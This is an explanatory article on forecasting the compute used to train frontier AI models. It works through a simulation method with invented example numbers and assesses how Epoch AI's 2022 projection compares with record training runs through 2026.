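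Nesov's date is early partly because it is based on the cost of a whole system, which developers can use to train many models. *AI in 2030* put each frontier model's share of the hardware cost at hundreds of millions of dollars, growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, costs would take 6.5 years to grow from $500 million to Carey's $200 billion ceiling, but only 2.3 years from the $25 billion cost of Nesov's system. The affordability argument therefore depends on whether the ceiling applies to one training run or to the hardware behind it.

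So far, AI companies have had more money than the pessimists expected. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Both rates exceed the 2.35-fold growth in Nesov's calculation, though that spending also pays for running models for customers. Revenue can't triple every year for long, because by You and Bye's calculation it would match today's world economy in about six years.

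Chip supply now looks like the tighter constraint. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, a 20 percent share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. For their compute to keep growing fourfold after that, investment in AI chips and data centres, already close to $1 trillion a year, would have to more than double annually.

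A similar calculation gives a date for the trend change in the largest training runs. According to *AI in 2030*, a frontier run occupies about 2.5 percent of the world's installed AI computing capacity. Suppose one run could occupy at most a quarter, close to the share of US capacity that Epoch AI assumed in 2024. Training compute that grows fivefold a year would reach this limit in 3.0 years if installed capacity grows 2.3-fold a year, and in 4.5 years if capacity grows threefold. Counting from September 2025, training compute would reach the limit between 2028 and 2030, or somewhat later if training runs get longer.

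Some suppliers are already struggling to keep up. Maruccia reports in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* that supply of the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips will meet only about 60 percent of demand by the end of 2027. The chairman of SK Group, whose subsidiary SK Hynix makes more than half of this memory, expects the shortage to last through 2030. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) cites a common expectation that AI will use most of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity by 2030. Chipmakers could then no longer increase supply by switching production from other chips, and AI computing capacity could no longer grow at its current rate.

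Serving customers also competes with training for chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply it is growing three- to fourfold.

Growth could also slow without a clear break. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using the result. Renting chips takes almost no time, but building a large data centre takes one to three years and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors are also likely to wait for the returns from one expansion before paying for the next. A simple extrapolation puts OpenAI at a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but the longer lead times delay this to about 2035. Training runs could keep growing fivefold a year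 for another year or two by taking a larger share of each company's compute.

OpenAI's reported spending forecasts also point to a slowdown. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) converted them into compute in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They projected that the company's total research compute would grow at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

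These limits would slow growth by very different amounts. If training runs stop getting longer, compute could still grow about 3.6-fold a year. If developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, growth in their compute falls towards growth in the total supply, which has recently been two- to threefold a year. If budgets stop growing, Nesov estimates that compute would grow 1.4-fold a year. A forecaster including all three limits should therefore draw the cause of the slowdown first, then a date and a slower growth rate that fit that cause.

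The distribution also needs updating as time passes. Epoch AI's November 2026 update still shows fivefold growth, so a forecaster starting from an older distribution should remove most of the probability from dates that have already passed and scale up the rest. Dates in the past year or so should keep some probability, because a slowdown that began in 2026 would barely affect a trend fitted to six years of data.

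## How do thousands of simulated paths become a median and a band?

A simulation turns the distributions for the growth rates and the trend-change date into a distribution for compute at each future date. The procedure is mostly sorting, and readers can check an invented example with round numbers by hand.

### The procedure

1. Write a formula that gives compute at any future date from the uncertain inputs.
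2. Give each input a probability distribution, or give several inputs a joint distribution if they depend on each other.
3. Draw one random value for each input.
4. Put the drawn values into the formula to calculate one path.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are, say, 10,000 paths.
6. At each date, sort the 10,000 values and take the median and the values about 250 places from each end, which are the limits of a 95 percent band.
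7. Join the medians into a line and shade the area between the limits.

JCGM (2008), a guide from an international committee on measurement, groups these steps into formulation (1 and 2), propagation (3 to 5) and summarising (6 and 7). Only formulation requires knowledge of the subject, and the rest is computation.

### Five paths by hand

Suppose compute grows by *a* OOM a year until year T and by *b* OOM a year afterwards. By a later year h, total growth in OOM is

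aT + b(h − T) = bh + (a − b)T

The right-hand side is the growth from applying the slow rate b over the whole period, plus an extra a − b for each fast year. Before year T, total growth is ah.

The three inputs are independent and have normal (bell-shaped) distributions. The fast rate *a* averages 0.60 OOM a year with a standard deviation of 0.04, which gives a 90 percent interval of about 3.4- to 4.6-fold annual growth. The slow rate *b* averages 0.18 OOM a year with a standard deviation of 0.02. The trend-change date T averages year 10 with a standard deviation of 3 years, so fast growth most likely ends between years 5 and 15.

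In the first of five draws, *a* is 0.57, *b* is 0.19 and T is 6.2. Fast growth contributes 0.57 × 6.2 = 3.53 OOM. Slow growth over the remaining 11.8 years to year 18 contributes 0.19 × 11.8 = 2.24 OOM, for a total of 5.78 OOM.

| Path | a | b | T | Growth by year 5 | By year 10 | By year 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 6.2 | 2.85 | 4.26 | 5.78 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 8.9 | 3.15 | 5.79 | 7.15 |
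| 3 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 11.5 | 2.90 | 5.80 | 7.84 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 14.8 | 3.05 | 6.10 | 9.67 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 7.7 | 3.00 | 4.99 | 6.27 |

The median of these five paths is 7.15 OOM at year 18. With 10,000 paths it would be about 7.4, close to the 7.44 that the average inputs give (0.18 × 18 + 0.42 × 10). The 95 percent band at year 18 runs from about 4.9 to 10.1 OOM, or roughly 80,000-fold to 14 billion-fold growth.

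### Where the width comes from

Uncertainty in *a*, *b* and T gives growth at year 18 a standard deviation of about 1.34 OOM. An error in *a* accumulates over about 10 fast years, so its standard deviation of 0.04 becomes 0.40 OOM. An error in *b* accumulates over the 8 slow years and becomes 0.16 OOM. Each year of error in T replaces a year of slow growth with a year of fast growth, or the reverse, which changes the total by 0.42 OOM, so T's standard deviation of 3 years becomes 1.26 OOM.

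For independent inputs, variances (the squares of standard deviations) add up:

0.40² + 0.16² + 1.26² = 1.77

The inputs also multiply each other in the formula, which adds another 0.02. The square root of 1.79 is 1.34. T alone supplies 1.26² = 1.59 of the 1.79, or about 89 percent. (The calculation ignores the 0.4 percent of paths on which growth is still fast at year 18, but they change the result by less than 0.01 OOM.)

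So in this example, better data on past growth would hardly help. Halving the standard deviation of *a* would reduce the total from 1.34 to 1.29 OOM, while halving that of T would reduce it to 0.77. This is a problem for the forecaster because T is the input that depends mostly on judgement.

The balance shifts at longer horizons.

| Year | Median growth (OOM) | Spread from T | Spread from a | Spread from b | Total standard deviation | T's share of variance |
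|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 7.4 | 1.26 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 1.34 | 89% |
| 30 | 9.6 | 1.26 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 82% |
| 50 | 13.2 | 1.26 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.55 | 66% |

Once growth has slowed on nearly every path, the forecast error from T and *a* stops growing. A path that slowed three years early is 1.26 OOM behind at both year 18 and year 50. The error from the slow rate keeps growing, but it wouldn't match the error from T until year 73.

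### When the inputs depend on each other

Drawing *a* and T independently is convenient but not always right. Faster growth reaches a spending ceiling sooner, so high values of *a* should tend to come with low values of T. If their correlation is −0.5, the two errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation at year 18 falls from 1.34 to about 1.14 OOM. A correlation of +0.5, which might arise if commercial success both sped up growth and prolonged it, would raise the standard deviation to about 1.52 OOM.

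Dependence between the trend-change date T and the slower growth rate *b* that follows it could matter more in the long run. If computation gets cheaper slowly, budgets run out early and growth is also slower afterwards. The standard deviation at year 50 is 1.55 OOM when T and *b* are drawn independently, and about 1.85 OOM when their correlation is +0.5.

When inputs depend on each other, JCGM recommends drawing them from a joint distribution, and adds that the inputs can sometimes be rewritten in terms of more basic, independent quantities. For compute, one such quantity is the rate at which computation gets cheaper. A simulation could draw that rate once per path and use it to calculate both the trend-change date and the slow growth rate, so the forecaster would not have to guess the correlation between them.

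### Reading the median line

The median line on a chart need not match any of the simulated paths, even though it looks like a typical future. Among the five paths above, path 5 is the median at year 5 and path 2 is the median at years 10 and 18. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Model Forecasts*, describe such a line as a sequence of separate summaries and note that it is smoother than the individual paths. In the example, the median line bends gradually over many years, although each path bends sharply at its own trend-change date.

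The median line can also differ from the path with average inputs. That path has grown by 6.0 OOM at year 10, when its fast growth ends. The median of all the simulated paths at year 10 is about 5.7 OOM, or half as much compute, because a trend change before year 10 lowers the total at year 10, but a later one can't raise it. By year 18, nearly every path has slowed and the gap has almost disappeared.

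The average amount of compute is a poor substitute for the median. Among the five paths, average growth by year 18 is about 950 million-fold, and path 4 accounts for 98 percent of it. The median is 14 million-fold. For the full simulation, a normal approximation on the log scale gives

mean ÷ median = exp[(2.303 × 1.34)² ÷ 2] ≈ 117

The number 2.303 is the natural logarithm of ten. Only about 6 percent of the paths end above this mean, and about half of the mean comes from roughly the top ten paths in 10,000. A second run with new random draws could therefore give a noticeably different mean.

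In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) forecast median costs because the median, unlike the mean, doesn't depend on an estimate of the variance. In their model, uncertainty about the trend also makes the mean grow without limit at long horizons. The median path at a given date is also the same whether paths are sorted by FLOP or by the logarithm of FLOP, because both put the paths in the same order.

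### Reading the band

A band computed separately at each date is a pointwise band. At any one date, 95 percent of the simulated paths are inside a 95 percent pointwise band, but fewer than 95 percent stay inside it for the whole forecast.

In the example, almost every path is still growing fast at year 1, so the paths outside the band are those with an unusual *a*. At year 18, most of the paths outside the band have an unusual T. The two groups are largely different paths, since the correlation between growth by year 1 and growth by year 18 is only about 0.3. Roughly 9.5 percent of paths are outside the band in at least one of those two years, and including the years in between can only raise that figure.

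Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues (2020) show in *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* that pointwise bands can badly mislead. They imagine an island where epidemiologists know everything about a virus except when it will arrive. Every simulated epidemic has the same shape and peaks at more than 4,000 cases. But the peaks fall on different days, so on any day most of the curves are well below their peaks, and the summary chart suggests a peak of 2,000 to 3,000. In one set of 500 COVID-19 simulations for Denmark, 67 percent of the peaks were above the 75th percentile for their day.

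Compute paths only rise, so they have no peaks of this kind. But they do cross each other, and Juul and colleagues found that pointwise summaries are reliable only in special cases, such as when each curve keeps the same rank throughout.

The same simulation can produce a band that contains 95 percent of whole paths. In the method that Perez-Diaz and colleagues describe, the computer records each path's greatest distance from the centre, measuring the distance at each date in that date's standard deviations. The 95 percent quantile of these distances is the number of standard deviations by which the band must extend on each side. In the compute example, this number would rise from 1.96 to about 2.2 if the band had to cover only years 1 and 18. Covering more dates would require a somewhat wider band.

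*Think Before You Forecast* (2026) applied a related method to real data. It set the width of each band using the largest past error over 96 time steps, and the bands contained 88 to 90 percent of whole trajectories, against a target of 90 percent. That method needs many past forecasts. Bands built only from simulated paths, as in the compute example, have the right coverage only if the simulation's model is right.

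Some questions can't be answered from either kind of band. Suppose a chip manufacturer wants the probability that compute will grow by more than 3 OOM between years 10 and 18. The forecaster finds it by counting the paths on which this happens. In the example, the probability is about 11 percent, because this much growth generally requires fast growth to last until late in year 13 or beyond. Shuffling the year-18 values at random among the 10,000 paths would leave the median and the pointwise band unchanged, but it would completely change the growth between years 10 and 18 on almost every path. Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove more generally that infinitely many sets of paths share the same distributions at each date and still give different answers to questions like this one. Anyone who may want to ask such questions later should keep the paths or the code that generates them.

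### Crossing dates

Many users of a compute forecast want to know when compute will reach a particular level, such as a legal threshold. Each simulated path reaches that level at some date, and sorting those dates gives a median and an interval.

Engineers use the same calculation to predict when a worn part will fail. Clark, Min and colleagues (2025), in *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models*, treat the date on which each simulated wear path crosses a failure threshold as one draw from the distribution of failure dates. For paths that only rise, they give the rule

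probability of crossing by date t = probability of being at or above the threshold at date t

If paths only rise, those above a threshold on a given date have already crossed it, and the rest have not. A reader can therefore get crossing dates from a published pointwise band by drawing a horizontal line at the threshold. The line meets the upper edge of a 95 percent band at the date by which 2.5 percent of paths have crossed, the median line at the median crossing date, and the lower edge at the date by which 97.5 percent have crossed.

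In the example, the median date for reaching 9 OOM of growth is about year 27, with a 95 percent interval from year 14 to year 43. For 6 OOM, the median is about year 11 and the interval runs from year 9 to year 24. This second interval extends much further after the median than before it because the earliest paths reach 6 OOM while growth is still fast, and the latest ones cover the remaining growth at the slow rate.

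The path with average inputs reaches 6 OOM in year 10, about a year before the median crossing date, because the compute paths bend. The two dates are the same for wear that follows a straight line with a random slope, according to *Experimental Designs for Accelerated Degradation Tests Based on Linear Mixed Effects Models* (2021).

If a path reaches a level L after its trend change, the crossing date is

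(L − (a − b)T) ÷ b

One more year of fast growth adds 0.42 OOM, which would otherwise take 0.42 ÷ 0.18 = 2.3 years of slow growth, so it brings the crossing date forward by 2.3 years. For a distant threshold, the 3-year standard deviation of T becomes a 7-year standard deviation in the crossing date, which is why intervals for crossing dates often look very wide next to the uncertainty in the inputs. If compute crosses a threshold before the trend change, the crossing date doesn't depend on T.

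A simulation that stops too early can distort crossing dates. In the example, about a third of the paths haven't reached 9 OOM by year 30. A forecaster who discarded them and took the median of the rest would get year 23. Counting them as crossing "after year 30" gives the correct median, year 27.

Reading sideways also fails if compute can fall. Some paths would then pass the threshold and drop back below it, so the share above the threshold on a given date would be smaller than the share that had reached it by then. The forecaster would have to record the first crossing on each path instead. A forecast of the largest training run to date avoids this problem because that quantity can't decrease.

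### One rate per path, or a new one every year?

In step 3, each path gets one fast rate and one slow rate and keeps them, as in Epoch AI's 2022 projection. If a forecaster instead drew a new growth rate for each path every year, uncertainty about the rates would add much less to the spread.

Suppose fast growth lasts ten years and its rate has a standard deviation of 0.04 OOM per year. If each path keeps one rate throughout, its deviation from the average adds up every year, so the spread grows in proportion to time and reaches 10 × 0.04 = 0.40 OOM. If each path draws a new rate every year, fast and slow years partly cancel, so the spread grows with the square root of time and reaches only √10 × 0.04 ≈ 0.13 OOM. In the worked example, drawing both rates yearly would narrow the band only slightly, because T causes most of its width. The standard deviation at year 18 would fall from 1.34 to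 about 1.27 OOM.

Whether to draw a growth rate once per path or again each year should depend on what the uncertainty is about. A bootstrap interval describes uncertainty about a single long-run rate. That uncertainty doesn't average out over the years, so drawing from the interval again each year is a mistake. Yearly draws suit real fluctuations, such as a delayed data centre or an unusually large training run.

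Both kinds of uncertainty exist, and Farmer and Lafond combine them in one formula. For a forecast τ years ahead, with a trend estimated from m past yearly changes, the expected squared error is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from yearly shocks that accumulate, and the second from misjudging the long-run rate. The two are equal when τ = m, so with 15 years of data, the shocks cause most of the error in forecasts less than 15 years ahead, and the misjudged rate causes most of it beyond that. A version of the model in which each shock partly carries over to the next year fit the forecast errors for 53 technologies well.

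Population forecasters face the same choice. In *Random Scenario Forecasts Versus Stochastic Forecasts*, Tuljapurkar, Lee and Li (2004) compared two methods. One draws future birth and death rates from expert opinion and moves smoothly towards them, much as a compute path follows its drawn rates. The other fits a statistical model to historical data, and its forecasts for different years are much less correlated.

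A simulation that draws only one set of rates per path leaves out yearly shocks. Suppose each year's growth in the example also varied independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2 OOM. Over 18 years, the shocks would have a combined standard deviation of √18 × 0.2 = 0.85 OOM, raising the total from 1.34 to about 1.58. The proportional increase would be much larger in the first few years, when T hardly matters and the band is narrowest. A smooth projection's band can therefore be too narrow in the near term even if its long-run spread is reasonable.

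### How many paths are enough?

Two runs of the same simulation give slightly different medians, because each uses different random draws. This simulation error shrinks with the square root of the number of paths, so four times as many paths halve it. For a roughly normal distribution, the standard error of the median is

1.25 × standard deviation ÷ √(number of paths)

With a standard deviation of 1.34 OOM and 10,000 paths, the standard error of the median is 0.017 OOM, or about 4 percent of the compute. The edges of the band are less precise because fewer paths lie near them. At year 18, the standard error of each edge is about 0.04 OOM.

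Measurement scientists often want more precision than that. JCGM suggests at least 200,000 draws for a 95 percent interval and notes that a million will often give its length correctly to one or two significant digits. It also describes an adaptive procedure, in which the computer adds batches of draws until the results stop changing by more than a chosen tolerance. Generating a million paths takes little computing time with a formula this simple, and would reduce the error in the median to under 0.002 OOM.

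The band at year 18 would still be more than 5 OOM wide. Moving the average trend-change date from year 10 to year 11 would shift the median by 0.42 OOM, more than 20 times the simulation error with 10,000 paths. Simulating more paths could not show which year was the better choice.

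## What did Epoch AI's 2022 projection say, and how has it fared?

Epoch AI's 2022 median projection for the largest training run was about 8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 5 × 10^28 in 2030. Since the start of 2025, the largest run known to Epoch AI has stayed within a factor of four of the median. But this record rises in jumps. It went above the projection's 95 percent band in February 2025, and after July 2025 it didn't rise again for more than a year.

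### The biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much training compute a transformative AI system would need, meaning one that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra used six "biological anchors", each of which bases the requirement on something in nature, from the computation a human brain does while growing up to the computation done by all of evolution. Judging by the dates in Epoch AI's projection, the anchors' median requirements range from about 10^29 to 10^41 FLOP.

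To turn a requirement into a date, Cotra also forecast how much compute developers would have, using separate forecasts of compute prices, spending and algorithmic progress. Epoch AI kept Cotra's requirements but replaced the forecast of available compute with the trend in actual training runs. That trend already reflects growing budgets and falling prices, but not better algorithms, which let developers get the same result with less compute.

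Omitting algorithmic progress has a large effect on the dates. If algorithms had improved threefold a year since 2020 and continued to do so, the projection's median, adjusted for that progress, would reach the middle requirement of about 10^34.36 FLOP in around 2031 instead of 2046. Epoch AI later used that threefold rate in its study of the longest training runs. The authors presented their results as a projection of past trends, not a prediction, and the dates make more sense read that way.

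### Blending the two growth rates

Each of the 10,000 paths has a fast growth rate, a slow one and a trend-change date. Epoch AI drew the rates from bootstrap resamples, after averaging the slow one with Moore's law, and drew the date from its mixture of three scenarios. At any time t, the path's growth rate is a weighted geometric mean of the two rates:

g* = g_fast^w × g_slow^(1 − w)

Weighting doubling times of 6 and 20 months equally gives a geometric mean of √(6 × 20), or about 11 months. An ordinary average of the two growth rates would give a doubling time of about 9 months, so the geometric mean implies slightly slower growth.

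The weight w depends on how far the path has come towards its trend-change date R:

w = exp(−(t − 2022)² ÷ (2(R − 2022)²))

This is the right-hand half of a bell curve. It equals 1 in 2022 and falls towards 0, slowly at first, so growth on these paths has no sharp bend. If R is 2034, compute doubles every 6.0 months in 2022, every 6.9 months in 2028 and every 9.6 months in 2034. Even in 2046, it takes only 17 months to double.

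### The projected compute

The table gives the projected compute of the largest model. The doubling times are calculated from the medians.

| Year | Median (FLOP) | 95 percent band | Median's doubling time since previous row | Anchors passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10^25.90 | 10^25.33 to 10^26.14 | – | 0 of 6 |
| 2030 | 10^28.67 | 10^26.71 to 10^29.47 | 6.5 months | 0 of 6 |
| 2040 | 10^32.42 | 10^29.27 to 10^34.71 | 9.6 months | 1 of 6 |
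| 2050 | 10^35.26 | 10^31.78 to 10^38.86 | 12.7 months | 3 of 6 |
| 2060 | 10^38.10 | 10^34.35 to 10^42.49 | 12.7 months | 5 of 6 |
| 2070 | 10^40.79 | 10^36.83 to 10^45.49 | 13.4 months | 5 of 6 |
| 2080 | 10^43.32 | 10^39.04 to 10^48.18 | 14.3 months | 6 of 6 |

The band widens from 0.8 orders of magnitude in 2025 to 9.1 in 2080, when its upper edge is more than a billion times its lower edge.

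In 2030 the band reaches 1.96 OOM below the median but only 0.80 OOM above it. The asymmetry comes from the trend-change date. A path whose trend changes in 2025 misses several years of fast growth by 2030, but delaying a change from 2035 to 2045 adds very little by 2030, because growth is still fast on both paths. The upper edge therefore depends mainly on the growth rate, while early trend changes make the lower edge lower. By 2060 the band extends further above the median than below it, since the paths with late trend changes have had many more years of fast growth than the rest.

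(The caption of Epoch AI's chart describes the shaded region as two standard deviations around the median. Such a region would be symmetric, so the intervals in the table must be quantiles or something similar.)

### When compute reaches the anchors

| Anchor | Median date | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest requirement | August 2030 | January 2029 to May 2038 |
| Median requirement, 10^34.36 FLOP | August 2046 | June 2039 to July 2060 |
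| Highest requirement | May 2072 | January 2057 to June 2089 |

These dates are when the band's upper edge, median and lower edge reach 10^34.36 FLOP. Drawing straight lines between the rows of the compute table gives spring 2039, October 2046 and January 2060, all within about six months of the published dates. That is as close as one could expect from a table with ten-year gaps.

The 2030 band is skewed toward lower compute, so the dates here are skewed later. The interval for the lowest requirement starts about a year and a half before its median date and ends nearly eight years after it.

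### Do the equations match the results?

Epoch AI says the weight is exactly one half at the trend-change date, but the printed formula gives exp(−½), or about 0.61. The weight takes 1.18 times as long to fall to one half, so a path with a trend-change date of 2034 is halfway between the two growth rates in early 2036. Changing the formula to match the description would lower that path's compute by about 0.8 OOM in the long run. The printed formula may still be more useful, because in the long run it adds 5.3 OOM to what slow growth alone would produce, close to the 5.1 OOM from a sudden switch in 2034.

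The formula for the paths has a more serious problem. Epoch AI prints it as

C(t) = C(2022) × e^(g*t)

where t is now the number of years since 2022. This is correct if the growth rate is constant. But g* falls over time, and the formula multiplies the current rate by all the years that have passed, as if compute had never grown any faster. A correct calculation adds up the growth in each year at that year's rate. For a path with a trend-change date of 2034, the two methods give very different totals.

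| Year | Weight w | Doubling time | Growth since 2022, added up year by year | Growth since 2022, formula as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0.88 | 6.9 months | 3.4 OOM | 3.1 OOM |
| 2034 | 0.61 | 9.6 months | 6.1 OOM | 4.5 OOM |
| 2040 | 0.32 | 13.5 months | 8.0 OOM | 4.8 OOM |
| 2046 | 0.14 | 17.0 months | 9.4 OOM | 5.1 OOM |

As printed, the formula makes compute rise by only 0.6 orders of magnitude between 2034 and 2046. Moore's law alone would add 2.2 orders of magnitude in that time, so the formula can't be what Epoch AI intended.

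The simulation itself probably did accumulate growth. Epoch AI's published median rises by 6.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) between 2025 and 2040, close to the 6.2 OOM rise in the example path when growth accumulates. The printed formula, taken literally, gives that path a rise of only 3.1 OOM.

The later decades are harder to explain. By the 2070s nearly every path should be close to its slow rate, with a doubling time of about 20 months, but the published median still doubles every 14 months. Between 2040 and 2080 it rises by 10.9 OOM. With a 20-month slow rate and the printed weights, a path with a trend change in 2034 would rise by 7.7 OOM over the same period, and even one with a change in 2040, the date in the most optimistic scenario, by only 9.2 OOM. The simulation's slow rate may have been faster than the article describes, its weight may have faded more slowly, or the cause could be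 something else in the code. The article's text isn't enough to tell which.

This affects the main result. Starting from the published median for 2025, a path with the average trend-change date of 2031 and a 20-month slow rate would reach 10^34.36 FLOP in about 2056, ten years later than the published date of August 2046. The published date is therefore best treated as the output of a particular program that the printed equations don't fully reproduce. The figures for 2025 and 2030 are less of a concern, because the same calculation comes within about 0.3 orders of magnitude of the published growth between those years.

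### The record since 2022

By Epoch AI's current estimates, five models have held the record since spring 2022: PaLM (April 2022), GPT-4 (March 2023), Gemini Ultra (December 2023), Grok 3 (February 2025) and Grok 4 (July 2025).

Comparing them with the projection requires values for dates between 2025 and 2030. The values in the next table come from straight lines between the published figures on a log scale. Each figure is assumed to apply on 1 January, which fits the published median crossing date better than mid-year does.

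| Date | Largest known run | Record (FLOP) | Projected median | Projected 95 percent band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Gemini Ultra | 10^25.70 | 10^25.90 | 10^25.33 to 10^26.14 |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 | 10^26.54 | 10^25.97 | 10^25.37 to 10^26.23 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 10^26.70 | 10^26.19 | 10^25.47 to 10^26.49 |
| September 2026 | Grok 4 | 10^26.70 | 10^26.84 | 10^25.80 to 10^27.27 |

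At the start of 2025, the record for training compute was a little below the projection's median. Grok 3 then raised the record sevenfold, or by 0.85 orders of magnitude, which is more than the width of the 2025 band. When Grok 4 came out in July, its compute was about 3.3 times the median and 1.6 times the band's upper edge. Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run in September 2026, but by then the projected median had risen above it.

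This is a good result for a forecast made three to four years earlier. Compute rose 200-fold from PaLM to Grok 4, and the median forecast's largest error since the start of 2025 was a factor of 3.7, just after Grok 3.

The miss in 2025 is also smaller than the uncertainty about how much compute the models used. Epoch AI allows for a threefold error in either direction even in its most confident compute estimates, so Grok 4 might have been inside the band. The estimates also change. Around mid-2025, Epoch AI listed Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and rated the figure as high-precision, but the newer figure is 3.5 × 10^26. Grok 3 was above the band at release on either figure.

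The pause strongly affects any growth rate calculated from the record alone. The record grew 5.1-fold a year from PaLM to Grok 4, but only 3.3-fold a year from PaLM to September 2026, because it did not rise in the last 14 months. Epoch AI's dashboard still showed fivefold growth a year in November 2026 because it fits a line to models going back to 2020.

### Why the record jumped and then paused

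A record training run needs a huge number of chips at once, so the record tends to jump when a developer finishes a larger data centre and decides to use much of it for one model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a 2025 AI newsletter article, describes how difficult that decision had become. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them. OpenAI would probably have had to tie up around half its chips for three months, which Josh You thought "would be pretty irresponsible". The company also needed chips to run experiments and to serve its customers, and serving customers took about 44 percent of its compute by one estimate.

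Data centre size was a further obstacle. According to Transformer, only xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis seemed large enough to train such a model on one site. Other developers would have had to spread the work across several sites, which is less efficient. This helps explain why xAI set both records in 2025.

OpenAI had previously made each new generation of GPT about 100 times larger than the last. Doing that every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold a year, which You considered unrealistic. Doing it every three years might be feasible, but would still require almost fivefold growth a year.

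Developers had also found a cheaper way to improve their models. In pretraining, the first and traditionally most expensive stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training "reasoning" models made extra post-training far more valuable. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, these methods could match a model's performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a developer spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance for $20 million and $2 million.

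OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. It could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and more high-quality training tasks, and competitors were pressuring it to release something soon. Its total spending on research compute still grew, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, because experiments used so much compute, which a projection of the largest final training run doesn't include.

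Other developers did the same. Epoch AI found that most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. The training runs that set compute records didn't always produce the best models.

Epoch AI expected the pause to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, the $2 million in the example would grow to $200 million in eight months, and post-training would no longer be a cheap alternative. Epoch AI thought growth in training compute would then probably return to its earlier trend, though perhaps not for long.

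### Has the record really paused?

Developers may have done larger runs that nobody else can measure. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used at least 10^25 FLOP. It gave no compute figure for eight of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and rated only nine of the estimates as high-precision.

Epoch AI has a method for inferring training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5.0. Epoch doesn't use the method on reasoning models, because their scores may relate differently to training compute. As reasoning models came to dominate the frontier, the record of known training compute came to depend more on the few developers whose hardware or public statements reveal how much they used.

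The best indirect evidence about 2026 concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI published its losses for 13 models in November 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss (on a log scale) fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that the models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 span almost three years but have similar losses, except for GPT-4.5. That fits the account that OpenAI had a long pause in pretraining.

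The faster improvement since February could mean that OpenAI has started training much larger models, but better algorithms also reduce loss. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, but gives no FLOP figures. An online commenter, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research progress to the computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. If so, OpenAI may well have exceeded Grok 4's training compute without disclosing it.

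Anthropic's figures suggest the opposite. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve on December 4, 2026. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them far less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. That is under a fifth of Grok 4's compute. At least one Claude model may have used more, and some outsiders guess that the largest runs of 2026 exceeded 10^27 FLOP.

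Kaplan's comparison also shows how much developers can improve models without more pretraining. IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same pretraining loss, yet their scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards.

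An undisclosed run of 10^27 FLOP in September 2026 would have been slightly above the projected median and well inside the band. So the main uncertainty is whether the true record is above or below the median.

### How much can one path prove?

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's bands, and it should be about 95 percent for a 95 percent band. Measuring it requires many separate forecasts, but the record of training compute is only one path.

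Checking that path more often doesn't help much, because its positions at nearby dates are closely related. The known record was above the band from February 2025, when Grok 3 came out, until about November, when the rising upper edge passed Grok 4. A forecaster who checked every month would have counted about nine misses, all due to two models from one company, while one who checked only each January would have counted none.

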